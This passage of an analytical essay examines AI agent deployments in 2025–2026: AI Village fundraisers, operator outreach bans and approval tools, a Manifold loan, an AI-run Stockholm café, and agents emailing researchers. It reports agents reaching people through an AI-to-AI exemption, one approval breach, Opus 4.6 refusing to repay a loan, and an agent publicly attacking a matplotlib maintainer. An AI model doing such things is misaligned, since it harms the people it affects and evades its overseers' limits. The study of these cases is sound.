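Other critics objected to even trivial harm. In a thread begun by benatkin, one commenter argued that legitimate research would not directly affect real people without their consent. Another, da_grift_shift, listed educators, after-school programmes and charities among the recipients, and compared the emails to University of Minnesota research on the unsuspecting volunteers who maintain the Linux operating system.

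Together, these objections form an argument with three premises: the recipient did not agree to take part, the recipient bears the burden, and the benefit goes to the operators and the public. If all three are true, the operators are using other people's time for their own project without asking. The argument doesn't depend on how much time they use, so Binksmith's estimate that little was wasted doesn't refute it.

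Pike had not agreed to take part, but people rarely agree to a first email from anyone, including a fundraiser. One commenter made this point with the mock complaint "Sending emails without consent!" These emails differ in that they also make the recipient part of a public experiment. The notice at the bottom let Pike decide whether to reply, but the log already contained his name and address, and it was Willison who removed the address before publishing his extracts. The first premise is weaker for a public post, which singles out nobody and is subject to the site's rules. It fails for a person who writes to an agent first, at least if they know it is an agent. Even then, they have agreed only to a reply on the matter they raised. Van Rossum's "Stop" put him in contact with Opus 4.5, but it did not invite another email.

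The second premise, about the burden on recipients, is stronger for a fundraising email than for a thank-you. A request for money calls for a decision, and a conscientious recipient may spend time checking whether the charity and the sender are real. A public post takes each reader only a glance, though moderators may have to deal with it. People who write to an agent first have presumably decided that its answer is worth reading. The burden of the thank-you emails depended heavily on the recipient. Blake enjoyed hers, while Pike was angrier than he could remember being. An agent choosing names from general knowledge had no way to predict how either would react.

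The best defence of a fundraising email is that, if it works, it helps people who need medicine or food, and many of us accept a small nuisance for that. This defence requires an honest email with some chance of success, which rules out most of the autumn campaign. It also doesn't apply when an agent raises money for its own operator. Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published an email from an agent that had 24 hours to turn a $4.75 cryptocurrency wallet into $10. Under its three rules, it could not use its operator's identity, forge documents or get round identity checks, or claim to be human. The rules didn't restrict whom it could contact. A public post may benefit the operators just as much, but that is no objection if the post imposes on nobody. When an agent replies to someone who wrote first, that person gets something too.

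Nearly all the benefit of the thank-you emails was what AI Digest and its readers learned about how agents behave, so the third premise held in practice, even though the emails were meant to benefit their recipients. Pike and van Rossum had no say in whether to contribute to that knowledge. The argument therefore counts heavily against the thank-you emails, somewhat less against an honest charity appeal, and hardly at all against public posts and replies. Willison's remedy wouldn't meet this objection, because a reviewer at AI Digest can't consent on behalf of a stranger.

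### The instruction of 26 December

AI Digest's log summary dates the complaints by Abramov and van Rossum to 18:10 on 25 December. That can't be right for van Rossum, because Opus 4.5 didn't email him until 18:28 UTC that day. An agent also commented that the two complaints validated "Adam's new policy", which Binksmith announced at 18:00 on 26 December. Opus 4.5 therefore most likely found the complaints at 18:10 on 26 December, ten minutes after the operators had told the agents to stop. The summary praises the agents for changing course once they received complaints, but the operators initiated the change after seeing the public reaction to the email to Pike.

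The 18:00 instruction barred agents from emailing anyone who had not contacted them first. They turned to contributing to open-source projects instead, and at 18:37 Binksmith also ruled out comments and pull requests on GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to somebody else's code. It is public, but a maintainer has to review it, so it takes up a stranger's time much as an email does.

The agents then wrote a long internal guide to "consent-centric kindness". At 20:17 Atlas Goldberg, who had earlier contacted Opus 4.5 for an interview, suggested a website where people could ask the agents for help. The agents built a working form with consent boxes within hours and asked Binksmith for permission to launch it, but got no answer before the day's run ended.

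Binksmith had put the ban in both the agents' prompt and the chat, but no technical barrier prevented them from breaking it. Willison at first thought AI Digest should have disabled the email accounts. He then realised agents with a browser could sign up for free webmail elsewhere, so they would need an instruction anyway. But the agents had failed at many such sign-ups during 2025, so closing the accounts would probably have stopped most of the emails. AI Digest kept the accounts for the agents' other tasks and relied on the instruction. In 2026, it added a tool for requesting approval.

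## The second fundraiser, April 2026

A year after the first fundraiser began, AI Digest gave newer agents the same goal of choosing a charity and raising as much money for it as possible. Between 2 and 24 April 2026, they raised $510 from 17 donors for Doctors Without Borders (MSF), about 26 per cent of the $1,984 the first agents had raised. The new agents produced far more campaign material than their predecessors, but they aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, and for much of the campaign they needed permission to contact people.

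### The team and the charity

In the kickoff message, which AI Digest reproduces, Binksmith recommended choosing a charity that was "widely known and recognizable". In 2025 the agents had chosen by the estimated cost of saving a life, which led them to organisations that few people have heard of. Binksmith therefore strongly influenced the choice of Doctors Without Borders, although he didn't name a charity.

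He wanted the two fundraisers to be comparable, so he restricted the second one to a chat room called #best. Binksmith explains that this room holds the most capable model from each leading company, while the other agents share a room called #rest. The team was Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which moved into #best for this goal. The agents in #rest spent the same weeks on a role-playing game. According to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.7*, the agent of that name arrived on 17 April, and Kimi K2.6, an open-source model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, joined in the last days.

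Claude Opus 4.6 created the donation page, *AI Village Turns 1* (@claude.opus.46.model, 2026), on Every.org, a website that charges no platform fee, and set a target of $5,000. The page opens with the statement that a community of AI agents is raising the money, a fact missing from the first donation page of 2025.

### How the EA Forum and other sites responded

The new agents went to the EA Forum on their first day, unlike the earlier agents, who had waited until their last. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) introduced itself as an AI agent and called Doctors Without Borders one of the most effective global health organisations, "according to EA-aligned analysis", but didn't name any such analysis. It also claimed that the agents had collectively identified the cause as high-impact, without mentioning Binksmith's advice. It listed DeepSeek among the fundraisers, although DeepSeek was playing the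 game in #rest.

Gemini then posted two progress reports. On 3 April, Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) announced $65 from two donors and thanked everyone who had "read, upvoted, or supported" the appeal. Readers voted that comment down to −8. The second report, with $115 from three donors on 7 April, ended at −4. A moderator asked the agents to read the forum's norms. The moderator said the comments might be spam because they were promotional, and might be off topic because the agents hadn't made clear what the charity had to do with effective altruism. Unlike Rob Pike, the moderator didn't object to AI as such, and would probably have given a human newcomer who posted the same updates the same reply.

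Hashnode, a blogging site for programmers, deleted a post by Gemini for "not meeting community guidelines". In *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders*, gemini-3-1-pro (2026) took this as hostility to automated content, but Hashnode could give the same reason for deleting any advertisement. Tekofsky adds that Gemini also tried to post on Hacker News and on LessWrong, a discussion site with many readers interested in AI, and describes it as miffed to learn that its writing didn't look human.

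By 9 April, when the total stood at $205, Binksmith had forbidden all unsolicited outreach to humans, including posts on websites that had not expressed interest in having the agents there. His instructions after the December thank-you emails had covered only email and GitHub. Gemini cancelled a planned campaign on Indie Hackers, a site for people who start small online businesses, and listed Hacker News and the EA Forum as off limits.

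### Outreach approval

On 14 April, the operators gave the agents a way to ask for exceptions. To contact people or post on a website meant for people, an agent submits the recipient and the content of the message through a tool. The operators approve or deny the request. If they deny it, the agent receives a prompt not to go ahead.

Binksmith says the operators approve a message only if they expect it to provide substantial value to the recipient. They had noticed that agents often overestimated this value or didn't consider it. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who wrote to them first, or to contact AIs outside the AI Village.

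A charity appeal can hardly pass this test, because it asks the recipient to give something up for the benefit of a patient in another country. Some recipients may have been looking for a good cause or may enjoy supporting an unusual experiment, but an agent can rarely tell who they are. Taken literally, the test rules out most appeals to strangers, and the goal was difficult to reach without them. The operators had good reasons for the rule, but because of it the $510 is little evidence of how well the agents could have persuaded strangers.

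A technical fault on the tool's first day also lost every request the agents had submitted. Tekofsky repaired the tool on 15 April. Around then, gemini-3-1-pro (2026), in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, reported that the team had proposed outreach on several platforms and was waiting for a decision. It named Reddit, GitHub and the EA Forum as requiring approval. AI Digest's log summary, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, describes the approvals as slow but doesn't give the number of requests or how many the operators granted.

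The agents seem to have taken the rule seriously. AI Digest's (2026) biography of GPT-5.4, which covers its whole time in the experiment, mentions one breach. The agent published a repository of code and files when it had permission for only a single upload, and it admitted this. It also refused to post for other agents when their approvals allowed only them to send the message.

### A false target and a false deadline

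The agents spent the first 12 days trying to beat $232, which they mistakenly believed was the first fundraiser's total. They reached $235 on 10 April, and gemini-3-1-pro (2026) celebrated in *WE DID IT! $232 Benchmark Crushed*.

On the same day, gemini-3-1-pro (2026) wrote in *FINAL COUNTDOWN* that the campaign would end at exactly 2 pm Pacific time and needed another $15 to reach $250, but it continued for two weeks. The agents may have assumed that they were about to run out of time, because their working day ends at 2 pm, 10 April was a Friday, and goals usually change on Mondays. Or the operators may have extended the goal. The post ends with a note that there is no "3X match", presumably because an agent had earlier claimed that somebody would triple each gift.

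Binksmith corrected the target on 14 April. gemini-3-1-pro then edited an earlier post to give the true figure and asked readers to help the agents pass $2,000. The agents might have been more ambitious if they had known from the start that they needed $1,750 rather than $15. But the correction had no visible effect on donations. The agents collected about $300 in the 12 days before it and about $210 in the 10 days after.

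### Appeals to other AI agents

By 2026 there were several websites where AI agents wrote for each other. The agents published on the blogging platform ClawPrint, The Colony, the social network Moltbook and 4claw, which is apparently the site Tekofsky describes as 4chan for agents. According to Tekofsky, the agents addressed most of their fundraising promotion in 2026 to other AIs.

She says this happened because the agents had just spent a week interacting with agents outside the AI Village and "continued in that spirit". The operators' rules must have contributed as well, since appeals to AIs were the easiest ones they still allowed. When Binksmith banned unsolicited outreach to humans, Gemini wrote that the team would now concentrate on platforms that welcomed AI agents or where it already had a presence.

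Other agents rarely have money to give, so they have to pass the request on to humans. In its post of 10 April, Gemini asked "fellow agents" to continue telling their humans to donate. It credited the idea to a viewer, Minuteandone, whose advice it quoted as "Tell your human to donate to MSF". The agents had already chosen to write for other AIs before this suggestion.

The request could raise money only if another agent read it and mentioned it to a human who then donated. Many appeals probably failed at the first step. ClawPrint had 37 writers, and Claude Opus had written all but 190 of the site's 187,460 comments. On the agents' 4chan, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to suit its audience by appealing to anyone who might "want to put a human life ahead of the pronoun debate".

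Gemini noticed that the agents were repeating the same conversations among themselves and marked those threads in its memory as ones to avoid. When it later shortened its memory, it turned this sensible note into a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". An agent's notes about Heifer's refusal in 2025 had also become more dramatic than the event itself.

One gift did come from a human and an agent together, who signed on @claude.opus.46.model's page as a Claude Opus 4.6 from outside the AI Village and "his principal Evan". They recall talking with the agents during the "embassy goal", evidently the week of contact with outside agents, so the relationship began before the fundraiser. They don't mention any request to tell a human. Another donor, AliKelDev, had earlier posted a tweet to verify Gemini's account on Moltbook. These two gifts suggest that contacting other AIs, and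 opening accounts to do so, helped the agents meet a few people who were already interested in agents. The gifts are weak evidence that posting the same appeal hundreds of times worked.

Appeals to AIs also complicate outreach approval. The rule protects people from unwanted messages but exempts messages to AIs, and asking an AI to "tell your human" is a way to reach people through that exemption. This may be less intrusive than an email, because a good assistant would pass on only what its user might want to know, but an assistant that forwards everything gives its user the same spam from a more trusted source.

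### What Minuteandone and the operators contributed

Minuteandone influenced much of the human-facing campaign too. GPT-5.4 assumed it couldn't create a YouTube channel until Minuteandone told it that it could. It then published the campaign there, and Minuteandone pointed out that the links in the video descriptions were cut off. Minuteandone also suggested making a game, and the agents made two: a quiz about Doctors Without Borders and a memory game about medical supplies.

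The most important correction concerned a tool that generated thank-you letters. Minuteandone told the agents that it "feels kinda like your lying", because the letters weren't personal and didn't come from the agents. According to AI Digest, the agents listened and fixed each problem Minuteandone raised. The operators had given the agents similar warnings about honesty in 2025, but this time a viewer did part of the checking.

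Humans could no longer write in the agents' chat during the second fundraiser, so Tekofsky thinks it showed the agents' "fully autonomous capabilities". This is an exaggeration, given Minuteandone's role. Tekofsky herself also intervened. On 15 April, the day she repaired the approval tool, she urged the agents to go beyond posting links and "apply all your creativity".

The agents expanded their campaign site to 29 pages, made two videos, wrote guides to getting an employer to match a donation, and set up a live question-and-answer page for donors. When the total was $330 from 13 donors, Gemini announced a 48-hour challenge aimed at programmers (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026, *Sprint to $500*). It then offered code reviews and custom scripts in exchange for donations (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026, *New YouTube Video*). The total later stalled at $360 from 15 donors, so the sprint probably raised about $30.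 AI Digest doesn't mention anyone accepting the offer of a code review.

The agents also wrote a poem together and planned to reveal it once they had raised $500. A short poem, perhaps the same one, appeared under Gemini's corrected post when the total was $320. It includes the line "No scoreboard, no promise", although it comes directly below a request to help beat last year's record.

The sprint, the poem and the offer to trade code reviews for donations are the ideas most likely to have been the agents' own, because the published accounts don't mention anyone suggesting them earlier. The agents may still have thought of the poem and the code reviews in response to Tekofsky's call for creativity. A viewer suggested the YouTube channel and the games, but the agents decided what to put in them.

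### $510 or $505

AI Digest reports a total of $510, but Every.org's listing for the charity, Doctors Without Borders/Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), showed $505 from 16 supporters for the agents' fundraiser in August 2026. The fundraiser's own page still showed $505 in November. The agents had calculated their total from both Every.org and DonorDrive, the charity's own donation system, so the missing $5 probably came through DonorDrive. A refund after the campaign would also explain the difference.

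The better figure for the whole campaign is $510 from 17 donors, because $505 counts only the gifts on its main page. The total on that page did not change between August and November, so the page apparently received no more donations after the agents stopped promoting it.

The campaign had seemed stuck for days before the last two of its 17 donors gave $150 between them, raising the total from $360 to $510. AliKelDev was one of the late donors. AI Digest concludes that donations depended heavily on individual people finding the agents on their own.

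Five of the six donors listed on the page in November left messages, and all five addressed the agents or praised the experiment. One wrote, "You guys are precious!!" Another added a poem for the anniversary. Two of the five also praised the cause. Judging by these messages and the surviving ones from 2025, the donations look more like gifts from an audience than responses to a charity appeal.

### Why the fall in money has no single explanation

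The operators repeated the goal, but little else stayed the same.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Donors | 26 across two pages | 17 |
| Average gift | about $76 | $30 |
| Length | 38 days | 23 days |
| Running time, according to AI Digest | 66 hours | 93 hours |
| Agents | Four at a time, seven in total | Four, later six |
| Charity | Two charities, chosen by cost per life saved | One charity, after advice to pick a famous one |
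| Viewers | Could write in the agents' chat | Had to reach the agents elsewhere |
| Outreach to people | No approval needed | Banned during the campaign, then subject to approval |
| Twitter | 177 followers after three weeks | About ten followers |
| Rival attraction | None | A second group of agents playing a game |
| Novelty | The AI Village's first fundraiser | A repeat, when many people already used agents at work |

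The running time of the second fundraiser is uncertain. AI Digest counts "agent hours" the same way however many agents are running, so a five-day week at three hours a day counts as 15. The fundraiser covered 17 weekdays at four hours a day, or 68 hours instead of 93. If 68 is right, the operators came close to their aim of running both teams for a similar time.

The new agents should have benefited from more capable models and from a charity that donors were more likely to recognise. The closed chat, the limits on outreach and the shorter campaign probably hurt them. The new agents raised $1,474 less than the first group, but that difference combines the effects of all these changes with chance, so it doesn't show how much any one change mattered. For example, better models might have added about $1,000 while a smaller audience cost about $2,500, or better models might have made no difference.

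Tekofsky attributes the fall in donations mainly to a smaller and less excited audience. That is plausible, because viewers gave most of the money in 2025, but she doesn't give viewer numbers for either year. She blames the lack of excitement partly on the closed chat and partly on the fading novelty of agents, and comparing the two years can't separate these causes either. If AI Digest had let viewers back into the chat halfway through, a sudden rise in donations would have suggested that closing the chat had reduced them.

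The size of the gifts complicates her explanation. The number of donors fell by about a third, but the average gift fell by about 60 per cent. If the 17 donors of 2026 had given as much on average as those of 2025, they would have raised about $1,300. A smaller audience explains why fewer people gave, but not why the average gift was smaller. Perhaps viewers who couldn't talk to the agents felt less attached to them, or one or two generous people may have raised the average in 2025. Anyone who gave on both pages that year also counted as two donors.

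The timing of the donations makes chance look even more important. Most of the difference between the two years comes from one unexplained week in April 2025, when the first agents raised about $1,300. Without that week, they would have raised less than $700, not much more than the second team.

AI Digest could have tested the effect of newer models more directly by giving the older agents already running in #rest the same goal, charity and rules in the same weeks. Novelty and the closed chat would then have affected both teams. The teams would still have competed for the same viewers, and a single generous donor could have skewed the comparison, so AI Digest would have had to repeat the test several times. But nobody can repeat the novelty of the first fundraiser, which is why Tekofsky calls the project a field experiment.

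### The cost of raising $510

Binksmith puts the computing and infrastructure costs of the AI Village at about $10,000 a month. At that rate, 23 days cost about $7,500, or 15 times what the agents raised. Most of the agents weren't fundraising, however. Gemini counted 12 agents at the time, so if each cost the same, the original team of four accounted for about $2,500. The estimate is rough because models differ in price and Binksmith's figure may not apply exactly to April. But the fundraiser almost certainly cost more than it raised, so AI Digest could have helped more patients by giving the computing budget to Doctors Without Borders.

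As with the first fundraiser, the cost is a weak objection to an experiment meant to observe agents, and the amount raised is a poor measure of what observers learn. If one viewer had given $1,500 in the last hour, the second team would have raised more than the first, even if every agent had acted the same way. The operators could probably also have raised more by allowing unlimited emails and posts, but that would have burdened the people who received them. Anyone who plans to deploy an agent can benefit from knowing that one wrote 187,270 comments on a site with 37 writers, although those comments may have raised no money.

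Kokotajlo donated $100,000 to the project, about 40 times what the two fundraisers together collected for charity. His donation is a better guide to what supporters value than the fundraising totals are. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, he mentioned the $2,000 raised in the first fundraiser only as background.

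## Events, loans and suppliers in other deployments of 2026

In June 2026, AI Digest assigned Larissa Schiavo, who had hosted the 2025 park event as a volunteer, to help a team of agents for a week. Neither group of fundraisers had had a person whose job was to help them. Other agents that year hired staff, borrowed from a stranger or wrote to academics. These arrangements differed in whether people had a chance to stop an agent's mistakes and in who bore the consequences.

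### A week of Larissa Schiavo's time

AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026) reproduces the kickoff message of 8 June, in which Tekofsky told Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 to hold an event that humans could attend at a venue in San Francisco. The agents could decide everything else. They had a budget of $1,000, which Schiavo would spend at their request, and they could reach her in their group chat from nine to five. She could object to their plans or suggest alternatives, but Tekofsky wrote that her role was to support the agents' aims rather than her own.

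GPT-5.5 proposed a "Human × AI Field Day" and Opus 4.8 proposed a showcase and meetup. The agents had merged the two ideas before Schiavo greeted them. She offered them two venues, one for about 150 people and one for about 300. They picked the smaller, The Fold, and she signed the rental agreement. By mid-afternoon they also had a date and a working registration page. In 2025, the agents spent most of 26 days looking for a hall and ended up using a park. The newer models may well be better organisers, but the difference could also be due to Schiavo's help, because she knew the city's venues and could sign a contract.

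The agents kept a list of tasks for her in their shared repository. She went shopping at Costco, had materials printed at FedEx when her home printer broke, and tested the Wi-Fi, microphones and projector at the venue the day before. On the night of the show, she asked the agents to put the instructions for running it at the top of her list.

Schiavo also used her right to push back. When she objected to the agents' decision not to print any QR codes, they reversed it within an hour. GPT-5.5 had made about 20 additions to the repository on the first day, with plans for everything from food to volunteers. When she asked the agents to remove the duplication, they cut the plans down to one main document. Schiavo, whom the operators had appointed, also suggested projecting a page that would show guests' haiku and headlines as they came in. Claude Fable 5, which joined on the second day, did all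 the programming for the page and called it the Artifact Wall.

Fable 5 also checked the plans by imagining a guest called Sam, who was shy, not technical and unwilling to ask for help. It found an activity that would leave Sam stuck if the technology failed, and a sign with outdated times. The agents fixed both the same day. Fable 5 missed the event because Anthropic had suspended access to the model under a US export control directive.

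### Seventy sign-ups and fifteen guests

The agents still had to attract an audience. GPT-5.5 ranked journalists they might approach and drafted a notice for AI Digest's newsletter. The newsletter went out overnight, and 37 people had registered by the second day and more than 70 by the end of the week. Claude Sonnet 4.6's summary of the log contains no mention of an email to a journalist. Newsletter readers have chosen to follow AI Digest, so most registrants were probably viewers.

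Only 15 people came to The Fold on 13 June, eight fewer than had come to the park, although Schiavo had provided a room, a projector and a cake. Fewer people came than had registered, whereas in 2025 far more had come than the agents had found on their form. People can click "going" on a free event page without committing to attend, and some may have done it to show support. The agents also gave their guests five days' notice, compared with several weeks in 2025, though that year they didn't settle on a place until the last week.

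The agents spoke to the guests through a text-to-speech tool, with mixed results. Opus 4.8 took 69 seconds to respond to its first cue because it was consolidating its memory. Kimi K2.6 missed its turn in a later round of answers, and Schiavo eventually suggested that the others ad-lib. A guest called Toshi complained that the evening felt like a "generic AI creativity lab" and held a coat hanger up to the camera. One agent identified it as a utility knife, another as cloth or a strap, and a third as a blank white rectangle.

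Opus 4.8 told Toshi that the agents had played it safe because they couldn't see the room and were afraid of failing in front of people. This fits the plans, which had a paper fallback for nearly everything. But Opus 4.8 gave this explanation only after a guest criticised the event, and it may have been producing a likeable answer rather than recalling a reason.

The guests made 13 contributions to the Artifact Wall, including a proposal for a banquet of Dead Sea oceanographers at a dim sum restaurant. At Schiavo's request, the agents wrote a one-page guide for two of her friends, Aimee and Noah, who were there to help with the demonstrations and games. Another helper, called george, reminded the agents to use the text-to-speech tool.

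### A loan of 5,000 mana

In August 2026 each agent in the AI Village had its own job. Claude Opus 4.6 worked on making money, Claude Opus 4.5 ran a Substack newsletter, and GLM-5.2 looked after the other agents' well-being. Opus 4.6 traded on Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money called mana on future events. According to the subtitle of *The Ṁ5,000 Loan*, a post on AI Digest's website, a stranger lent the agent the mana, and the agent bet all of it on tennis and then would not repay the loan.

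*When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by a viewer called floomf2653, reconstructs the end of the episode from the AI Village's public recordings. The lender was a Manifold user called Bayesian, and the loan was due on 7 August. Opus 4.6 later said it would have to send Ṁ5,150, which probably included interest. The reconstruction starts on the day before the deadline, so it doesn't show whether the agent asked for the loan or Bayesian offered it.

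Late in the morning of 6 August, Opus 4.6 was still planning to repay. It had bet on the tennis player Jannik Sinner, then discovered that he had never won two of the Grand Slams it had credited to him. It wrote in its reasoning that the deadline was the next day and it should consider selling these bets, even at a loss. Just before two o'clock, Opus 4.5 wrote to three Manifold users about the planned sale and asked them to send money at once.

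Then someone broke into Opus 4.6's account and transferred most of its mana elsewhere. People later described this as "white hat" hacking, meaning the intruder intended no harm, but the agents couldn't know that. Opus 4.5 told the three users not to send anything. One of them, crthpl, asked Opus 4.5 to tell Opus 4.6 to send all its mana to Bayesian. Opus 4.6 sensibly refused to act on a relayed message so soon after the break-in and asked crthpl to email it directly.

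GLM-5.2 had begun monitoring the messages on Opus 4.6's public page. Bayesian was calling the affair a scam, crthpl was still urging repayment, and a third user had joined in. At 3:24 pm, GLM-5.2 concluded that this was "a coordinated 3-party pressure campaign" and warned the other agents. At 3:57, Opus 4.6 replaced an instruction in its memory to ignore all spam with one to ignore all pressure from the "loan campaign".

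By then the agent did not distinguish a request to repay the debt from an attempt to steal from it. Bayesian had received Ṁ100 by the next day, when a user called aydi offered to cover the debt. Opus 4.6 answered that it would not send Bayesian anything even if aydi gave it the full amount, because doing so would "gut my balance" and contradict its goal.

### Gifts that the agents misread

Many Manifold users tried to persuade Opus 4.6 to repay Bayesian. The site charges Ṁ10 to send a message and gives the fee to the recipient, and dozens of users paid it. One user, JimAusman, sent the agent Ṁ5,000 and asked it to use the money for the repayment. By the morning of 7 August, the agent had more than Ṁ5,800, so it could have repaid Bayesian in full and kept about Ṁ650.

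Three agents later wrote in a draft article that the community had spontaneously restored the stolen money through gifts. floomf2653 pointed out that most of the gifts were fees people paid to send Opus 4.6 messages telling it to repay the loan. Most of the senders also had mana at stake, apparently because they had bet on whether it would repay. JimAusman's gift was help from a human, but the agent ignored the request that came with it.

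On 7 August, Opus 4.5 reread its chat with aydi and found a message asking for all of Opus 4.6's mana to go to Bayesian. Opus 4.5 had relayed that request itself the day before. It had later told the other two users about Opus 4.6's refusal, but had forgotten to tell aydi. The message contradicted what the agents now believed about the affair, so Opus 4.5 wrongly concluded that somebody had impersonated it. GLM-5.2 accepted this as another example of the pattern it was tracking.

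According to floomf2653, GLM-5.2's warnings turned Opus 4.6 against repaying. The order of events supports this, since the agent planned to repay in the morning and stopped considering it after the warnings. But Opus 4.6 justified its refusal by its goal of making money, which it had from the start and which was a reason to keep the loan even without the warnings. Perhaps it needed both, because the goal gave it a reason not to pay and the talk of coercion let it treat not paying as a matter of principle. Opus 4.5 told its newsletter readers that an AI had held firm against public pressure.

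The reconstruction doesn't mention any operator telling the agent to repay or compensating the lender. AI Digest had introduced outreach approval in April to spare people unwanted messages, but a rule about first messages can't protect someone who has already handed over money. Bayesian lost only play money, but in an ordinary loan the lender would have had a contract and a borrower it could take to court.

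### A café with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a startup that had already opened an AI-run shop in San Francisco, opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026 (on 18 April, according to Business Today's *Meet Mona the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm*, 2026). An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, manages the café. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), it handles nearly everything from hiring to stock, while human baristas make and serve the coffee.

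Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* describes how Andon Labs gave the agent Mona a lease and some starting capital and told it to run the café. Hanna Petersson, a member of the company's technical team, said the company wanted to see which ethical questions arise when an AI employs people, before this becomes common. Mona could therefore choose suppliers, set prices, hire people and apply for permits, which were much wider permissions than those of the agents in the AI Village, who couldn't order a pizza in 2025.

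Mona ordered supplies carelessly. Andon Labs recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) that the agent ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly. The baristas put the strangest purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves, on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame".

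The agent's mistakes also made work for people outside the café. When Mona got an order wrong, it often sent the supplier several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. It also applied to the police for a permit to put tables outside. Mona could apply online because the service didn't require BankID, the electronic identification that Swedes use for most official business. It enclosed a sketch of the street, which it had never seen. The police sent the application back for revision and eventually approved it.

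The assigned goal explains the correspondence with suppliers, since a café has to buy things. It explains the permit for outdoor tables less well, since many cafés have none. Mona may have thought of the tables itself, or a member of staff may have suggested them.

It is also unclear whether the suppliers and the police knew that an AI was writing to them. Customers can find out more easily, because a large screen in the café describes the experiment and they can talk to Mona on a phone there. Business Today nevertheless claims that most of them don't know the manager isn't human.

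The café had taken in more than $5,700 when Daily Sabah reported on it, but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. New cafés often lose money at first, so this isn't yet evidence that Mona did the job worse than a beginner would have.

### Are suppliers and the police part of the experiment?

Willison thought the café was worse than the unwanted thank-you emails of December 2025. Pike had only received an email, while suppliers had to correct an agent's mistakes and the police had to examine a made-up drawing. Willison again called for a human to approve any action that affects outsiders.

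His criticism is stronger when the AI contacts the police than when it contacts suppliers. A supplier earns money from the café, knows that customers sometimes cancel orders, and can stop dealing with a bad one. It has also agreed to do business with the café, though perhaps not with an AI. The police can't turn away an applicant whose drawings are poor, and taxpayers pay for at least part of a second review. A human applicant might also submit a bad sketch, but could at least have looked at the street.

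Human approval would have taken little effort, because Andon Labs employed baristas who knew that the café had no stove, and any of them could have stopped the order for eggs before Mona sent it. Requiring approval would have taught the company less about how an agent manages a café without supervision, which was the point of the experiment. But the company could still have recorded the orders Mona tried to place and let a human decide whether to send them.

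### An agent's meetup in Manchester

On 1 April 2026, an agent called Gaskell hosted a meetup at a Motel One hotel in Manchester. Gaskell ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an AI assistant on their own computers and message it from their phones. According to the event's website, OpenClaw Manchester (2026), Gaskell organised and coordinated the meetup "entirely".

On the site, the organiser invites people to a free evening of talks, asks them to tell their friends, and offers companies sponsorship. Five people agreed to speak or give a demonstration, and the site lists Motel One and two technology companies as sponsors. The top of the page identifies the organiser as an AI, so anyone who registered there could know that an AI was inviting them.

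It is harder to establish how much of this Gaskell did on its own. The site doesn't mention a human operator or the instruction that led to the event, and a meetup about OpenClaw benefits from the claim that an OpenClaw agent organised it. The event had speakers and sponsors, which suggests that the appeals succeeded, but the organisers give no attendance figure and don't explain how they approached anyone. All five speakers work with AI or build things with it, and one works for a sponsor, Equal Experts. They may have accepted because they wanted to talk to possible customers, a reason that would apply whoever invited them.

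### A letter to a philosopher

Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, studies whether AI systems can be conscious. In late February 2026, he received an email with the subject "A note from an unusual reader". The journalist Stokel-Walker reports that it read like an ordinary letter about one of Shevlin's papers until the second paragraph, where the writer introduced itself as Claude Sonnet, running as an autonomous agent with persistent memory. It wrote that his work dealt with questions it actually faced.

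Alexander Yue, a student of physics and computer science at Stanford University, came forward as the agent's builder almost a month later. He told Fast Company that he had written it in 306 lines of code. He gave it wide capabilities, web access, a memory and a limited balance of credits to see what it would do. Unless Yue's instructions pointed it towards researchers, the agent chose Shevlin itself. A model that searches the web for material on its own situation could easily find Shevlin's papers.

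The published passages of the email don't ask Shevlin for anything, so it may not have been an appeal. It still had more effect than most of the appeals in the AI Village. Shevlin was surprised by how well it discussed a very recent paper and posted about it on Twitter. Futurism quotes him as saying there that this would have seemed like science fiction a couple of years earlier. Other agents saw the post and emailed him with further questions.

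Pike and Shevlin both received emails from Claude models that admitted to being AIs and praised or discussed their work. Pike was furious, while Shevlin was intrigued. Shevlin's agent had chosen its recipient better, since an email from an AI about its possible inner life is useful to someone who studies the subject. This doesn't show that agents have learned to find willing recipients, because the press is much more likely to write about a philosopher who gets a striking email than about twenty who delete one.

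Cameron Berg, who had published a study of what language models report about their own experience, received a similar email. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own*, an agent using the name "Isabella Cognita" asked to discuss his work and offered its own view as a contribution to his research. The email was an appeal because it asked for Berg's time. Despite the human-sounding name, the agent identified itself as an AI.

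### When the recipient says no

That month, an OpenClaw agent proposed a small change to the code of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. It was responding to a task that the maintainers had labelled as suitable for beginners. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, saw that an AI had written the proposal and closed it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and linked to it under the closed proposal.

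Listing tasks for beginners is a kind of invitation, so the agent's first message was less intrusive than an unexpected email. Its response to the refusal was much worse. Shambaugh said the agent tried to bully its way into the software by attacking his reputation. The agent later posted an apology, but Willison wrote at the time that it was still contributing to other projects and blogging about them.

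Some people on Hacker News doubted that the agent had acted by itself. Willison considered it plausible that it had, but noted that an operator could easily tell an agent to write such a post. The anonymous operator eventually contacted Shambaugh, but without the agent's instructions and logs, it isn't safe to call the attack unprompted. Shevlin, by contrast, learned who had built the agent that wrote to him and what it was for.

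### Assigned, paid, volunteered and sought

These cases differ most usefully in how the agents came by human help.

| Case | Assigned by operators | Paid for | Volunteered by followers | Sought from strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
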